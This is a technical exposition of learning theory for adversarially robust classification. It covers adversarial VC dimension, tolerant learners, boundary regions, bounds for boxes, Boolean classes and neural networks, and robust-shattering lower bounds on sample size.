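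1. Lay a grid over the input space, fine enough that every point is within γr of a grid point.
2. Run RERM as if the attacker could replace x only with grid points within (1 + γ)r of x. Call the result ĥ.
3. Label every new input the way ĥ labels the nearest grid point.

Suppose the final classifier mislabels an altered input z within r of x. The grid point nearest to z is within γr of z, so it is within (1 + γ)r of x, and ĥ mislabels it. Every robust error of the final classifier at radius r is therefore an error of ĥ under the grid attack. Because the grid attack has finitely many options per input, the counting bound gives a number of examples that is enough to bring ĥ within ε of the lowest grid risk in H. That lowest risk is no higher than the lowest risk at radius (1 + γ)r, because the grid attacker has fewer options than one who can use the whole ball.

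The number of grid points in a ball grows exponentially with n, but the sample size depends only on the logarithm of that number. If the attacker can change each of ten coordinates by up to r, and γ = 0.1, we can space the grid points 0.2r apart. Each coordinate then has at most 12 values in range, so k ≤ 12^10, and the grid attack has dimension at most about 43d. For a 28 by 28 pixel image, the same calculation gives a bound of about 2,800d.

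The 2025 paper also has a version without a grid. The learner runs RERM against the full ball of radius (1 + γ)r, then gives each new input the majority label of ĥ within distance γr. If this smoothed classifier mislabels z, then ĥ mislabels at least half of the small ball around z, which takes up a fraction (γ/(1 + γ))^n of the large ball around x. A finite set of points in the large ball, an ε-net, hits every error region of that size. The counting bound applies to these points, which the learner never has to construct because they are used only in the proof. This learner works in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, the classifier with the fewest errors on the full balls need not have the fewest on the nets, and the paper's modified learner needs the nets as input.

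Neither procedure returns a member of H, but both are called "almost proper" because they output a slightly blurred member. Leaving H is provably unavoidable in general, because for every r and n there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn under Euclidean balls in the realizable case, even with tolerance. So although the dimension is finite for the grid attack, tolerance does not make AVC(H, U) finite for the original attack.

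A condition on H can make the last step unnecessary. Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, consider regular classifiers, for which every point lies in some ball of points with the same label. If a regular classifier mislabels z, it mislabels a whole ball containing z, and a fine enough grid has a point in that ball. So RERM against the grid already gives a robust classifier, and the learner is proper. The perturbation sets can have any shape with diameter at most some number w. Here γ is a distance, and the comparison is with perturbation sets enlarged by γ on all sides.

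| Method | Condition on H | Output in H? | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, then nearest grid point | none | no | (dn log(n(1 + 1/γ)) + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| RERM, then local majority (realizable) | none | no | (d log d + dn log(1 + 1/γ) + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Tolerant RERM | regular | yes | dn log(nw/(εγδ))/ε² |

The first two rows omit further logarithmic factors, and the first row's dependence on ε improves to 1/ε in the realizable case. For balls of radius r, w/γ is 2 divided by the relative tolerance, so the third bound depends on the tolerance in much the same way as the others. All three bounds contain the product dn, whereas without an attacker n affects the sample size only through d. For halfspaces, where d = n + 1, the bounds are of order n² or slightly more, though RERM needs only order n samples against a fixed ball, without any tolerance.

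Halfspaces benefit from tolerance when the perturbation sets are irregular. Bhattacharjee and colleagues build perturbation sets for the halfspaces whose boundary passes within a fixed distance of the origin, and under these sets every proper learner fails, even in the realizable case. They cut a sphere into many small pieces and distribute the pieces among the perturbation sets, so that each halfspace fails on some of the examples and the learner can't tell which halfspace to pick. Halfspaces are regular, so the third row of the table covers this class with these perturbation sets. The pieces have to shrink as the number of examples grows, but tolerant learning ignores detail finer than γ.

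How much weaker the relaxed goal is depends on the data. For the evenly spread spam scores, a tolerance of 10 per cent at r = 0.1 raises the lowest robust risk only from 0.2 to 0.22. But suppose every legitimate message scores 0.4, every spam message scores 0.61, and the two kinds are equally common. A cut-off of 0.505 then makes no robust errors at r = 0.1, but at r = 0.11 every cut-off fails on at least half the messages, so the tolerant guarantee is useless.

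The sample size depends on log k, but a learner that checks each grid point does k checks per training example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that this much computation is sometimes unavoidable. If the learner can explore a perturbation set only by drawing random points from it, some classes require on the order of (w/γ)^n draws.

### Splitting the loss into errors and boundary crossings

A second way to bound the dimension allows infinite perturbation sets but assumes that x belongs to U(x), so the attacker may leave the input alone. A robust error on (x, y) then means that either h(x) ≠ y or h labels some z in U(x) differently from x. The second condition does not depend on y. The inputs that satisfy it form the boundary region of h, which Ashtiani and colleagues (2020) call the margin area. For a threshold with cut-off t and an attacker who can move scores by r, the boundary region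 is the interval [t − r, t + r).

Let b be the VC dimension of the class of boundary regions of the hypotheses h in H. The 2020 paper proves that RERM learns H properly if d and b are both finite. With s = d + b, the paper bounds the dimension of the robust loss class by about s log s and gives a sample size of order (s log s + log(1/δ))/ε².

The logarithm of s is not needed. On m examples, H produces at most (em/d)^d patterns of ordinary errors and at most (em/b)^b patterns of boundary crossings. Each classifier has one pattern of each kind, and together they determine its robust errors. The number of robust error patterns is therefore at most

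(em/d)^d (em/b)^b ≤ (2em/s)^s,

where the inequality holds because, for a given s, the left side is largest when d = b. Shattering requires 2^m to be no larger than this. That is the inequality for k = 2 perturbations with s in place of d, and solving it gives

AVC(H, U) ≤ 4.7 (d + b).

AVC(H, U) also bounds b. An input x lies in the boundary region of h exactly when h makes a robust error on both (x, +1) and (x, −1). The robust losses on 2m labelled examples therefore determine the boundary crossings on m inputs, and the same counting argument gives b ≤ 4.7 AVC(H, U). So for a class of finite VC dimension, the adversarial VC dimension is finite exactly when b is. The 2020 theorem covers the same classes as the condition that AVC(H, U) be finite, but boundary regions are often easier to recognise than robust losses.

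For halfspaces under a norm-bounded attack, for example, the boundary region is a slab around the separating hyperplane. A slab is the intersection of two halfspaces, so b is finite. Ashtiani and colleagues believe b is finite for most natural classes and attacks. For the point functions on a grid, the boundary regions are the cubes that raised the dimension. The bound can be loose because it treats errors and boundary crossings as unrelated. For thresholds, where d = 1 and b = 2, the count gives an upper bound of 13, but the true dimension is 1.

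The overlap between the two causes also matters to a learner. The 2020 paper describes two classifiers on seven inputs, each with an ordinary error rate of 1/3 and a boundary region of probability 1/3. For the first classifier, all the probability of both the error set and the boundary region falls on a single input, so the robust risk is 1/3. For the second, the two sets overlap only partly, and the robust risk is 1/2. Under a second distribution, the classifiers swap roles while all four probabilities stay at 1/3, so a learner cannot tell from these probabilities alone which classifier is better.

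In the realizable case the overlap is irrelevant, because the best classifier has no errors of either kind. The learner can then find boundary crossings without labels. It looks for a classifier that makes no ordinary errors on a labelled sample and whose boundary region contains no input from a separate unlabelled sample. If the samples are large enough to keep the ordinary error and the probability of the boundary region each below ε, the robust risk is at most 2ε. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes (d + log(1/δ))/ε labelled inputs and (b + log(1/δ))/ε unlabelled ones. An attack that makes b much larger than d therefore increases only the number of unlabelled inputs needed.

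## Boxes, Boolean functions and neural networks

Counting perturbations or boundary crossings gives an upper bound on the adversarial VC dimension of many classes, but the bound is often loose. For axis-parallel boxes, a short calculation gives the exact dimension, and attacks that perturb each coordinate separately do not raise it. For neural networks of a fixed size, a theorem from logic implies that the dimension is finite under the usual attacks, but it can still be far above the network's ordinary VC dimension, contrary to a published claim.

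### Axis-parallel boxes

A box classifier labels x as +1 if a_i ≤ x_i ≤ b_i for every coordinate i. For example, a laboratory might call a patient's blood values normal if each lies in its own range. In n dimensions, the VC dimension of this class is 2n. Suppose U(x) is also a box, the set of points z with l_i ≤ z_i ≤ u_i for every i, where the bounds l_i and u_i may depend on x in any way.

- On a positive example, the classifier is right exactly when its box contains U(x), which means a_i ≤ l_i and b_i ≥ u_i for every i.
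- On a negative example, the classifier is wrong exactly when its box meets U(x), which means a_i ≤ u_i and b_i ≥ l_i for every i.

Either way, the example sets one limit on each of the 2n side positions of the classifier's box. If we treat the side positions as the coordinates of a point, each example corresponds to an orthant, a region with one limit in every coordinate. The error pattern shows which orthants contain the point.

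No set of 2n + 1 examples is shattered. For each of the 2n coordinates, choose the orthant with the strictest limit. This gives at most 2n orthants, so at least one remains. A classifier that lies in all the chosen orthants satisfies every limit, so it lies in the remaining orthants too. Therefore no classifier lies in all the chosen orthants and outside the rest, and AVC(H, U) ≤ 2n.

If the attacker can move every coordinate by up to r, the dimension is exactly 2n. To show that 2n examples can be shattered, we use positive examples at distance 1 from the origin, one in each direction along each axis. We can produce every error pattern by starting with the cube of points whose coordinates lie between −r and r, then moving a face outwards by 1 for each example we want the box to classify correctly. With four blood values, the dimension is 8 with or without an attacker, and 10,300 examples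 are enough in the realizable case for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

The upper bound holds even when the perturbation boxes have different shapes. Suppose the data lie in the plane and an attacker can change each feature by up to 10 per cent of its value. The adversarial VC dimension of box classifiers is then at most 4, whereas the counting argument for halfspaces gave a bound of 9 under the same attack.

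It matters that the perturbation sets are boxes, because the polygons G_i that gave halfspaces infinite dimension in the plane also give box classifiers infinite dimension. The point s_P belongs to G_i exactly when the pattern P marks example i as an error, so a small enough box around s_P meets only the polygons that contain s_P. If all the labels are −1, this box errs on exactly the examples that P marks. Only negative examples cause this problem, because a box contains a set exactly when it contains the smallest box around that set.

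### Boolean inputs

If the inputs are strings of n bits, every class H is finite, and its adversarial VC dimension is at most log₂|H|. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d ≥ 1 has at most 2^(dn) + 1 members on the 2^n strings. Since the adversarial VC dimension is an integer, AVC(H, U) ≤ dn for every attack U. Halfspaces have d = n + 1, so their bound is n(n + 1).

Counting classifiers can also give a better sample size than the dimension does. In the realizable case, a classifier with robust risk above ε makes no robust errors on m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Adding up these probabilities shows that (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. Gourdeau applies this bound to conjunctions, which are rules such as "bit 2 is 1 and bit 5 is 0". There are 3^n + 1 of them. For n = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 2,300 examples are enough, whereas the realizable formula with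 D = 158 asks for about 203,000. For halfspaces whose integer weights have absolute values adding up to at most W, Gourdeau's bound is of order

(n + min(n, W) log(n + W) + log(1/δ))/ε.

Gourdeau uses the exact-in-the-ball loss, which compares a hypothesis h with the true concept c at the altered input, but the counting argument is the same for the original-label rule.

Very strong attacks make the dimension very small. Suppose the attacker can flip all n bits. Under the exact-in-the-ball rule, h then has an error at every input if it differs from c anywhere, and at no input otherwise. This leaves only two possible loss functions, so the dimension is at most 1.

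If the attacker can flip up to n − 1 bits, Gourdeau proves that the dimension is at most 2 for every class. From x, the attacker can reach every string except the opposite of x, which has every bit flipped. Suppose the losses shattered three inputs. Then some pair c and h would give an error at the first input and none at the other two. Because there is no error at the second input, c and h can differ only at its opposite. The attacker can reach that string from the third input, where there is also no error, so c and h must agree there too. They therefore agree everywhere, which contradicts the error at the first input.

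Halfspaces attain the value 2 on the all-zeros and all-ones strings because one function can be constant while the other differs from it nowhere, everywhere, only at the all-zeros string or only at the all-ones string. The earlier argument for halfspaces applies to every class under the original-label rule, so the bound of 2 also holds under that rule when n ≥ 2.

### Classes defined by polynomial inequalities

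When the inputs are real numbers, a class usually has infinitely many members, but a few real parameters often describe each of them. Goldberg and Jerrum (1995), in *Bounding the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Concept Classes Parameterized by Real Numbers*, gave a general bound for such classes. Suppose that p real parameters describe each classifier, and that its label at x depends only on which of s polynomial equations and inequalities hold. If these have degree at most g in the parameters and the coordinates of x, then

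VC(H) ≤ 2p log₂(8egs).

For m fixed inputs, the signs of ms polynomials in the p parameters determine all m labels. A theorem of Hugh Warren bounds the number of sign patterns by (8egms/p)^p, which grows only polynomially in m. Shattering the inputs requires at least 2^m sign patterns, so m cannot be too large.

The bound applies to any robust loss we can write in this form. Under a Euclidean attack of radius r, a halfspace makes a robust error when y(w·x − b) ≤ 0 or (w·x − b)² ≤ r²‖w‖². These are two polynomial inequalities of degree at most 4, so the bound for ten features is 163, while the true dimension is 11.

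Removing the phrase "some z in U(x)" is harder for most classes, but the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem guarantees that we can do it when polynomial inequalities define both the class and the attack. Any statement built from such inequalities with "there is" or "for all" is equivalent to one without these phrases, and finding that equivalent statement is called quantifier elimination. In the simplest case, thresholds on a line, "some z within r of x lies below t" becomes x − r < t.

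Gourdeau applies elimination to the exact-in-the-ball loss for pairs of halfspaces in n dimensions, with a Euclidean attack. The original statement has five inequalities of degree at most 2. After elimination, there may be 10^(Cn²) inequalities of degree 10^(C′n), for some constants C and C′. The Goldberg–Jerrum bound multiplies the logarithm of these numbers by the number of parameters, 2n + 2, so the dimension is at most of order n³. The 2022 paper *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* contains the same cubic bound. Under the original-label rule, the dimension is only n + 1.

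The cubic growth comes from the method. A Euclidean attacker gains nothing by moving perpendicular to both weight vectors, so we can restrict the alteration to the plane they span, which leaves two unknown coordinates instead of n. The inequalities depend on the input and the parameters only through the values of the two linear functions at x, the lengths of the weight vectors and their inner product. Eliminating the two unknowns therefore gives a number of inequalities that does not grow with n, and the Goldberg–Jerrum bound is then of order n. No bound of lower order is possible, because the losses still shatter n + 1 points if c is constant.

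*Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (2026) gives a more general improvement. The paper studies how to tune several settings of a learning algorithm from data. Its proof counts connected regions of parameter space on which the truth of the statement cannot change, instead of writing out the full formula. For robust losses with an n-dimensional perturbation, this gives a dimension of order pn log(gs), compared with p(p + n)n log(gs) from the full formula.

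### Why fixed networks have finite dimension

Many networks use the exponential function, for example in sigmoid units and in the attention layers of transformers, so polynomial inequalities do not describe them. Logicians have a broader notion that does. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets, called definable sets, with these properties:

- It contains every set that polynomial inequalities describe.
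- Unions, intersections, complements and products of definable sets are definable, and so are their projections, the shadows that remain when we drop a coordinate.
- Every definable subset of the line is a finite union of points and intervals.

The last property rules out endless oscillation. The sine function on the whole line is not definable, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points. The one-parameter classifiers with infinite VC dimension also use this function. Alex Wilkie proved that the exponential function is allowed.

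A family of classifiers described by a definable condition on x and p real parameters has finite VC dimension. *A Guide to NIP theories* (2012) credits Michael Laskowski with first connecting this kind of condition in logic to the VC dimension. *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) shows that the theorem covers most standard networks of fixed size, including convolutional networks and transformers with a fixed input length, even when the weights are arbitrarily large. On N inputs, such a network produces at most CN^p labellings, where C depends on the architecture but not on the inputs.

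The theorem also applies to robust losses if the network and the attack are definable. The combinations of x, y, z and network weights for which z is in U(x) and the network mislabels z then form a definable set. Dropping z leaves the combinations of x, y and weights for which some z in U(x) causes an error, and this projection is also definable. The theorem then implies that AVC(H, U) is finite.

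The theorem covers any fixed network with threshold units or ReLU units, which output the larger of 0 and their input, under attacks bounded in ℓ₁, ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ distance. For definable classes and attacks, it also confirms the belief of Ashtiani and colleagues that boundary regions usually have finite VC dimension. The theorem does not apply to the plane construction for halfspaces, because its polygons need more and more corners and no single definable condition describes them all.

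Kratsios and colleagues mention robust learning only as a direction for future work. The closest published work is *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026), which combines quantifier elimination with the Goldberg–Jerrum bound for the setting where agents move their test points to obtain a label they prefer.

The theorem gives no usable sample size, because the proof does not compute C. The number of robust error patterns is at most C′N^p, with the same exponent p as without an attacker, but C′ can be much larger than C. Even the ordinary bounds are of little use for large networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the VC bound for networks with sign activations becomes informative only when the number of examples is at least on the order of the number of weights. Many networks have far more weights than training examples and still generalize.

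### Networks with sign activations

Qi and Wilder tried to derive an explicit bound for networks in which every neuron is a halfspace classifier. Let |E| be the number of weights, counting one bias per neuron. Without an attacker, the VC dimension is at most of order |E| log|E|, and they state the same bound for the adversarial VC dimension.

Qi and Wilder's proof multiplies the numbers of patterns that the individual neurons can produce. This is valid without an attacker, because each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. An attacker alters only the first layer's inputs. Halfspaces have the same dimension with and without an attack, so the proof keeps the same count for each first-layer neuron and multiplies as before.

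The multiplication fails because all the neurons receive the same altered input. For example, suppose the input is x = 0 with the label −1, and the attacker can change it to any z between −1 and 1. In one network, the first neuron outputs +1 if z ≥ 0.5, the second outputs +1 if z ≤ −0.5, and the network outputs +1 only if both neurons do. The attacker can change either neuron's output but can't make both +1, so the network is always right. A second network combines its neurons in the same way, but their conditions are z ≥ −0.5 and z ≤ 0.5. The attacker can again change either neuron's output, but z = 0 makes both +1, so the network is wrong. In both networks, the corrupted version of each neuron outputs ⊥ at x, so the corrupted neurons do not determine whether the network makes a robust error.

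### A network that breaks the bound

The stated bound is also false for some sparse networks. In the following construction, the attacker guesses the binary digits of a number stored in the weights, and the network only has to check the guess, which takes far fewer neurons than extracting the digits.

There is one example, labeled −1, for each pair (k, j) with k and j between 1 and N. Its input has 3N coordinates. The first N select a stored number, with +1 in position k and −1 elsewhere. The next N select a digit in the same way, with +1 in position j. The last N are for the guess and are all 0. If the attacker can move each coordinate by up to r, with 0 < r < 1, the first 2N coordinates keep their signs, but the attacker can give the last N any signs.

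The network stores integers W₁, …, W_N of N binary digits each and works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron per coordinate rounds it to 0 or 1.
2. In the second layer, two neurons compare the guess, read as a binary number, with the selected W_k. One tests whether the guess is at least W_k, and the other whether it is at most W_k.
3. Another N neurons in the second layer test, for each position, whether the guessed digit is 1 and the selector points to that position.
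4. The output is +1 if both comparisons succeed and one of the digit tests does too.

The attacker can force an output of +1 on example (k, j) exactly when the j-th digit of W_k is 1. For N = 2, storing the binary numbers 10 and 11 gives errors on (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 2), but not on (1, 2). Since we can choose the N² digits freely, the robust losses shatter all N² examples.

The network has 14N + 5 weights, including biases. For N = 1,000, there are 14,005 weights and a million shattered examples. Under Qi and Wilder's inequality, 2^m ≤ (em)^|E|, the number of shattered examples would be at most about 273,000. The adversarial VC dimension of these networks therefore grows at least like |E|², while the ordinary one grows at most like |E| log|E|.

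This example requires sparse connections. If every neuron received input from the whole preceding layer, the network would have about 12N² weights, and a million shattered examples would not contradict the bound. The proof would still have a gap for such networks, but this construction does not show that their dimension exceeds the bound.

### An upper bound that allows for the shared input

A corrected count gives an upper bound close to |E|² when the attacker can move each coordinate by up to r. Let v be the number of first-layer neurons and n the number of inputs that they use. The network's robust errors depend only on which first-layer outputs the attacker can reach from each example and how the later layers label those outputs.

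The later layers receive one of at most 2^v possible strings. Qi and Wilder's multiplication is valid for these layers and gives at most (e2^v)^|E| ways of labelling all the strings. The attacker can reach a given string exactly when a set of linear inequalities has a solution in the cube around x. The signs of certain determinants show which strings the attacker can reach. These determinants have n + 1 rows, taken from the neurons' weights, the faces of the cube and one fixed row. There are at most (v + 2n + 1)^(n+1) of them per example, and each is a polynomial in the weights, so Warren's theorem bounds the number of sign patterns.

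Multiplying the two counts and comparing the product with 2^m gives a dimension of order at most

|E| (v + n log(v + n)).

Each first-layer neuron and each input used needs at least one weight, so v and n are at most |E|. The bound is therefore of order |E|² log|E| at worst, and the guessing network shows that no general improvement can remove more than the logarithmic factor.

### ReLU networks

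For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) puts the largest ordinary VC dimension between order WL log(W/L) and order WL log W. When L is fixed, both bounds are of order W log W.

The guessing construction also works with ReLU units and a fixed number of layers, so the adversarial VC dimension can again reach order W². The output of a ReLU unit changes gradually, which would let the attacker submit fractions as digits. To prevent this, a few more units per digit can measure how far the digit is from 0 or 1, so that the network outputs +1 only if the total deviation is tiny. The number of weights still grows in proportion to N.

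*The Cost of Robustness* (2025) studies how large a ReLU network must be to fit its training examples without robust errors. The network must be able to do this for every set of N points in n dimensions with a given separation between the two labels. Let ρ be the attack radius relative to that separation, with ρ = 1 the limit at which the perturbation sets of opposite labels touch. For ρ up to √(1 − 1/n), the ordinary VC dimension of such a class of networks must be at least of order N/(1 − ρ²), and the number of weights must be at least of order √(N/(1 − ρ²)). At the upper end of this range, the bound on weights is of order √(Nn), compared with √N for fitting the points without an attacker.

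The gap between the two dimensions matters for the guessing network when a learner runs RERM only once. RERM can fail as it does for the point functions, by storing numbers that give errors on every example outside the training sample. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound shows that if a learner votes over several networks, the number of examples it needs grows only like |E| log|E| for fixed ε and δ.

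## Robust shattering and the minimum number of samples

As in the point-function example, a large adversarial VC dimension can make RERM fail even when another learner needs no data. To prove that every learner needs many examples, we must find inputs whose labels a learner can't infer from other examples. Without an attacker, the inputs in any shattered set have this property, because H contains a perfect classifier for every labelling of the set. Fewer sets qualify when there is an attacker, because a perfect classifier must then be right throughout each input's perturbation set.

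### Labelling whole perturbation sets

In the simplest, strict version of robust shattering, H shatters inputs x₁, …, x_m if, for every choice of labels y₁, …, y_m, some classifier in H gives the label y_i to every point of U(x_i), for all i at once. The corresponding dimension is the largest m for which such inputs exist. Montasser and colleagues write it as dim_U× in their 2019 paper, and later papers, such as the 2025 paper by Ashtiani and colleagues, write it as VC_U.

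In terms of corrupted classifiers, the classifiers κ(h) must produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the m inputs without outputting ⊥. The adversarial VC dimension is less demanding because it accepts ⊥ wherever a pattern requires an error. For thresholds on a line, both numbers are 1. The cut-off x − r labels the whole interval from x − r to x + r as +1, and any cut-off above x + r labels the whole interval as −1.

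### Two inputs for each shared point

The strict version can be 0 even when the learner has something to learn. Suppose the only inputs are −1, 0 and 1, the attacker can move an input by at most 1, and H contains two threshold classifiers, with cut-offs 0 and 1. Both label −1 negative and 1 positive, so they disagree only on the input 0.

| Input x | U(x) | Labels from cut-off 0 | Labels from cut-off 1 |
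|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | {−1, 0} | −, + | −, − |
| 0 | {−1, 0, 1} | −, +, + | −, −, + |
| 1 | {0, 1} | +, + | −, + |

No perturbation set is all positive under one classifier and all negative under the other, so the strict version is 0. But the learner still has to decide how to label the point 0. If the data are positive examples at 1, the attacker can move them to 0, so the learner must label 0 positive. If the data are negative examples at −1, the attacker can move them to 0, so the learner must label 0 negative. Without data, the learner cannot know which case it faces.

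Montasser and colleagues define robust shattering to include such cases. H robustly shatters the points z₁, …, z_m if we can choose two inputs x_i⁺ and x_i⁻ for each z_i so that

- z_i lies in both U(x_i⁺) and U(x_i⁻);
- for every choice of labels y₁, …, y_m, some classifier in H labels all of U(x_i⁺) as +1 whenever y_i = +1, and all of U(x_i⁻) as −1 whenever y_i = −1.

The robust shattering dimension is the largest m for which H robustly shatters some set of m points. In the example, the dimension is 1, with 0 as the shared point, x⁺ = 1 and x⁻ = −1.

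### How the dimensions compare

For every class and attack,

strict version ≤ robust shattering dimension ≤ the smaller of VC(H) and AVC(H, U).

For the first inequality, suppose H can label the sets U(x₁), …, U(x_m) in every combination. We can set x_i⁺ = x_i⁻ = x_i and choose any point of U(x_i) as the shared point. H then robustly shatters these m points.

For every choice of labels y₁, …, y_m, the corresponding classifier gives each shared point z_i the label y_i. H therefore shatters the shared points in the ordinary sense, so VC(H) ≥ m.

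For AVC(H, U), take the inputs x₁⁺, …, x_m⁺ and label them all +1. If y_i = +1, the classifier for y₁, …, y_m labels every point in U(x_i⁺) as +1, so it makes no robust error on this example. If y_i = −1, it labels z_i as −1, so the attacker can cause an error by moving x_i⁺ to z_i, which is in U(x_i⁺). The 2^m choices of y₁, …, y_m therefore produce all 2^m error patterns.

The table compares the dimensions for several classes. Its last column gives the number of examples the best learner needs in the realizable case, for a fixed failure probability and ignoring logarithmic factors.

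| Class and attack | Strict version | Robust shattering | VC | AVC | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point functions on a d-dimensional grid, steps of 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | d to 2d | none |
| Classifiers with private errors on m examples | 0 | 0 | 1 | m | none |
| All functions on an infinite space, unlimited attacker | 1 | 1 | ∞ | 1 | 1 |
| n ≥ 2 separate copies of the three-input example | 0 | n | n | n | order n/ε |
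| Halfspaces in ℝ^d, Euclidean attack | d + 1 | d + 1 | d + 1 | d + 1 | order d/ε |

To robustly shatter even one point, a class needs a classifier that labels a whole perturbation set +1 and another that labels a whole perturbation set −1. Point functions never do the first and classifiers with private errors never do the second, so both classes have robust shattering dimension 0. The class for which Montasser and colleagues proved that every proper learner fails also has dimension 0. Its classifiers label only isolated points −1, so an improper learner can match the best of them without any data by labeling everything +1. Robust shattering dimension therefore does not measure the extra difficulty of having to choose a classifier from H.

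### The lower bounds

Let q be the robust shattering dimension. Montasser and colleagues prove that every learner, proper or improper, needs at least on the order of

(q + log(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable case, and

(q + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case.

They state this for every class, but the realizable bound holds only if q is at least 2. With an unlimited attacker and the class of all functions, q is 1, and a single example is enough for every ε and δ. The agnostic bound holds only if q is at least 1.

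In the proof for the realizable case, the labels of all but one of the shattered points appear only in rare examples. A fair coin toss for each i determines y_i. The data contain x_i⁺ with the label +1 if y_i = +1, or x_i⁻ with the label −1 if y_i = −1. The example for i = 1 has probability 1 − 8ε, and each of the other q − 1 examples has probability 8ε/(q − 1). For any outcome of the coin tosses, some classifier in H has zero robust risk, by the definition of robust shattering.

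Suppose the learner gets m = (q − 1)/(32ε) examples. On average, (q − 1)/4 of them are rare ones, so with probability at least 1/2 the sample contains at most half of the rare examples. For each missing example, the learner's classifier gives the shared point z_i some label, which is wrong with probability 1/2 because the sample contains no information about y_i. The attacker can move the example to z_i in either case. The expected robust risk is therefore at least

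(q − 1)/2 × 8ε/(q − 1) × 1/2 = 2ε.

The rare examples contribute at most 8ε to the risk, so for their average contribution to be 2ε, it must reach ε with probability at least 1/7. Multiplying this by the 1/2 above shows that, for some choice of labels, the learner misses the target with probability at least 1/14. A learner that must succeed 99 per cent of the time therefore needs more than (q − 1)/(32ε) examples.

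A classical proof for ordinary shattering uses the same probabilities, but in that proof each input is the same for either label. Here x_i⁺ and x_i⁻ can be different inputs, so a learner might be able to infer the label from the unaltered input alone. The attacker prevents this by moving both inputs to z_i.

The term log(1/δ)/ε comes from two distributions that differ only in an example of probability ε. This example is x₂⁺ in one distribution and x₂⁻ in the other. With fewer than about log(1/δ)/(2ε) examples, the learner never sees this one with probability at least δ, and then it can only guess the label of z₂.

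In the agnostic case, the data contain both versions of every example. For each i, one version has probability (1 + α)/(2q) and the other (1 − α)/(2q), where α is a small number proportional to ε. No classifier is right on both versions, since they share z_i and have opposite labels. The best classifier is right on the more common version for each i and has robust risk (1 − α)/2. To match it, the learner has to find out which version is more common for each i, which is like detecting a slight bias in each of q coins. This takes on the order of 1/α² observations per coin, or q/α² in total.

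### A class that the strict version misses

The strict version is at most q, so it also gives a lower bound, but it can be 0 even when no number of examples is enough. Montasser and colleagues show this by repeating the arrangement of the three-input example infinitely often in continuous space. If the attacker can move inputs on a line by up to 1, then for each i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the inputs 10i − 1 and 10i + 1 have the perturbation sets [10i − 2, 10i] and [10i, 10i + 2], which meet only at 10i.

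Every classifier in the class labels the left interval −1 and the right interval +1, except possibly at the meeting point. It labels everything outside the left intervals +1, again except possibly at the meeting points. The meeting points themselves can have any combination of labels. The only perturbation sets that a classifier can label entirely −1 are the left intervals, and no classifier labels one of those entirely +1. The strict version is therefore 0. But H robustly shatters all the meeting points, with 10i + 1 as the positive input and 10i − 1 as the negative one. The robust shattering dimension is infinite, so the class is not robustly learnable. (The published proof reverses two labels in the definition of the classifiers. Taken literally, it would leave no perturbation set entirely −1 and make the class trivial to learn.)

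The 2022 paper by Montasser and colleagues uses a similar class with a different attack, under which learning needs no data. For every n there are three inputs, x_n⁺, x_n⁻ and z_n. All classifiers label x_n⁺ as +1 and x_n⁻ as −1, and they can give the points z_n any combination of labels. The attacker can reach z_n from only one of x_n⁺ and x_n⁻, and which one can vary with n. From z_n, the attacker can reach the other two inputs, so every classifier errs on z_n. VC(H) and AVC(H, U) are both infinite, but the robust shattering dimension is 0. A learner that knows U can label each z_n to match the input from which the attacker can reach it.

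This learner needs access to the perturbation sets of inputs outside its sample. The 2022 paper calls a learner local if it has access to U(x) only for its training inputs, as RERM does. The paper shows that for every local learner and every sample size, some attack of this kind keeps the expected robust risk at 1/6 or more. The robust shattering dimension gives a lower bound even for learners with full access to U, so it does not reflect the difficulty that local learners face.

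### Whether a finite dimension is enough

A finite robust shattering dimension is necessary for learning, but nobody has shown whether it is sufficient. Montasser and colleagues left the question open in 2019, and in the 2022 paper they conjecture that a finite dimension is not sufficient, because the dimension could stay bounded while the number of examples needed grows without limit. A class is learnable if either its VC dimension or its adversarial VC dimension is finite, so any counterexample to sufficiency would need both to be infinite.

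The 2022 paper identifies a number that is finite exactly when a class is robustly learnable, and that gives the number of samples needed in the realizable case up to logarithmic factors. It comes from a graph in which each vertex is a dataset of n examples that some classifier in H labels without robust errors. Two datasets are joined by an edge if they differ in one example, and the two versions of that example have opposite labels and can be perturbed to the same point.

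A robustly shattered set of n points produces a cube in this graph. The cube has 2^n datasets, one for each labelling, and each dataset has an edge for each of its n examples. The conjecture was made because a group of datasets might have an edge for every example in each dataset without forming a cube. In classification with many labels, the Natarajan dimension is also based on cubes, and Brukhim and colleagues had shown that it does not characterise which classes are learnable.

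Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024), in *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, reported that the conjecture was still unresolved. They studied a related problem in which the learner must be computable, and defined a computable version of the robust shattering dimension. They proved that this dimension must be finite for such learning to be possible, but that finiteness is not sufficient. They suggest that their result may help resolve the conjecture, but it does not settle the conjecture because a class can be robustly learnable without being learnable by any computable procedure.

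The 2022 paper also proposes a simpler replacement for the graph-based number, namely the largest n for which some finite part of the graph gives every dataset an edge for each of its n examples. Without an attacker, this number is the VC dimension. In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri still listed as open the conjecture that this number determines the sample size. A month earlier, Montasser had settled another conjecture from the 2022 paper by proving that the graph-based number is at most of order VC(H).

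### Halfspaces and margins

For halfspaces on all of ℝ^d, the strict version is as large as the adversarial VC dimension, because we can place the inputs as far apart as we like. If the data must lie in a bounded region, the two can differ greatly. Suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions and the attacker can move them by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1. The strict version is then only 101, while the adversarial VC dimension is still 1,001, since positive examples can be arbitrarily close together and still form a shattered set.

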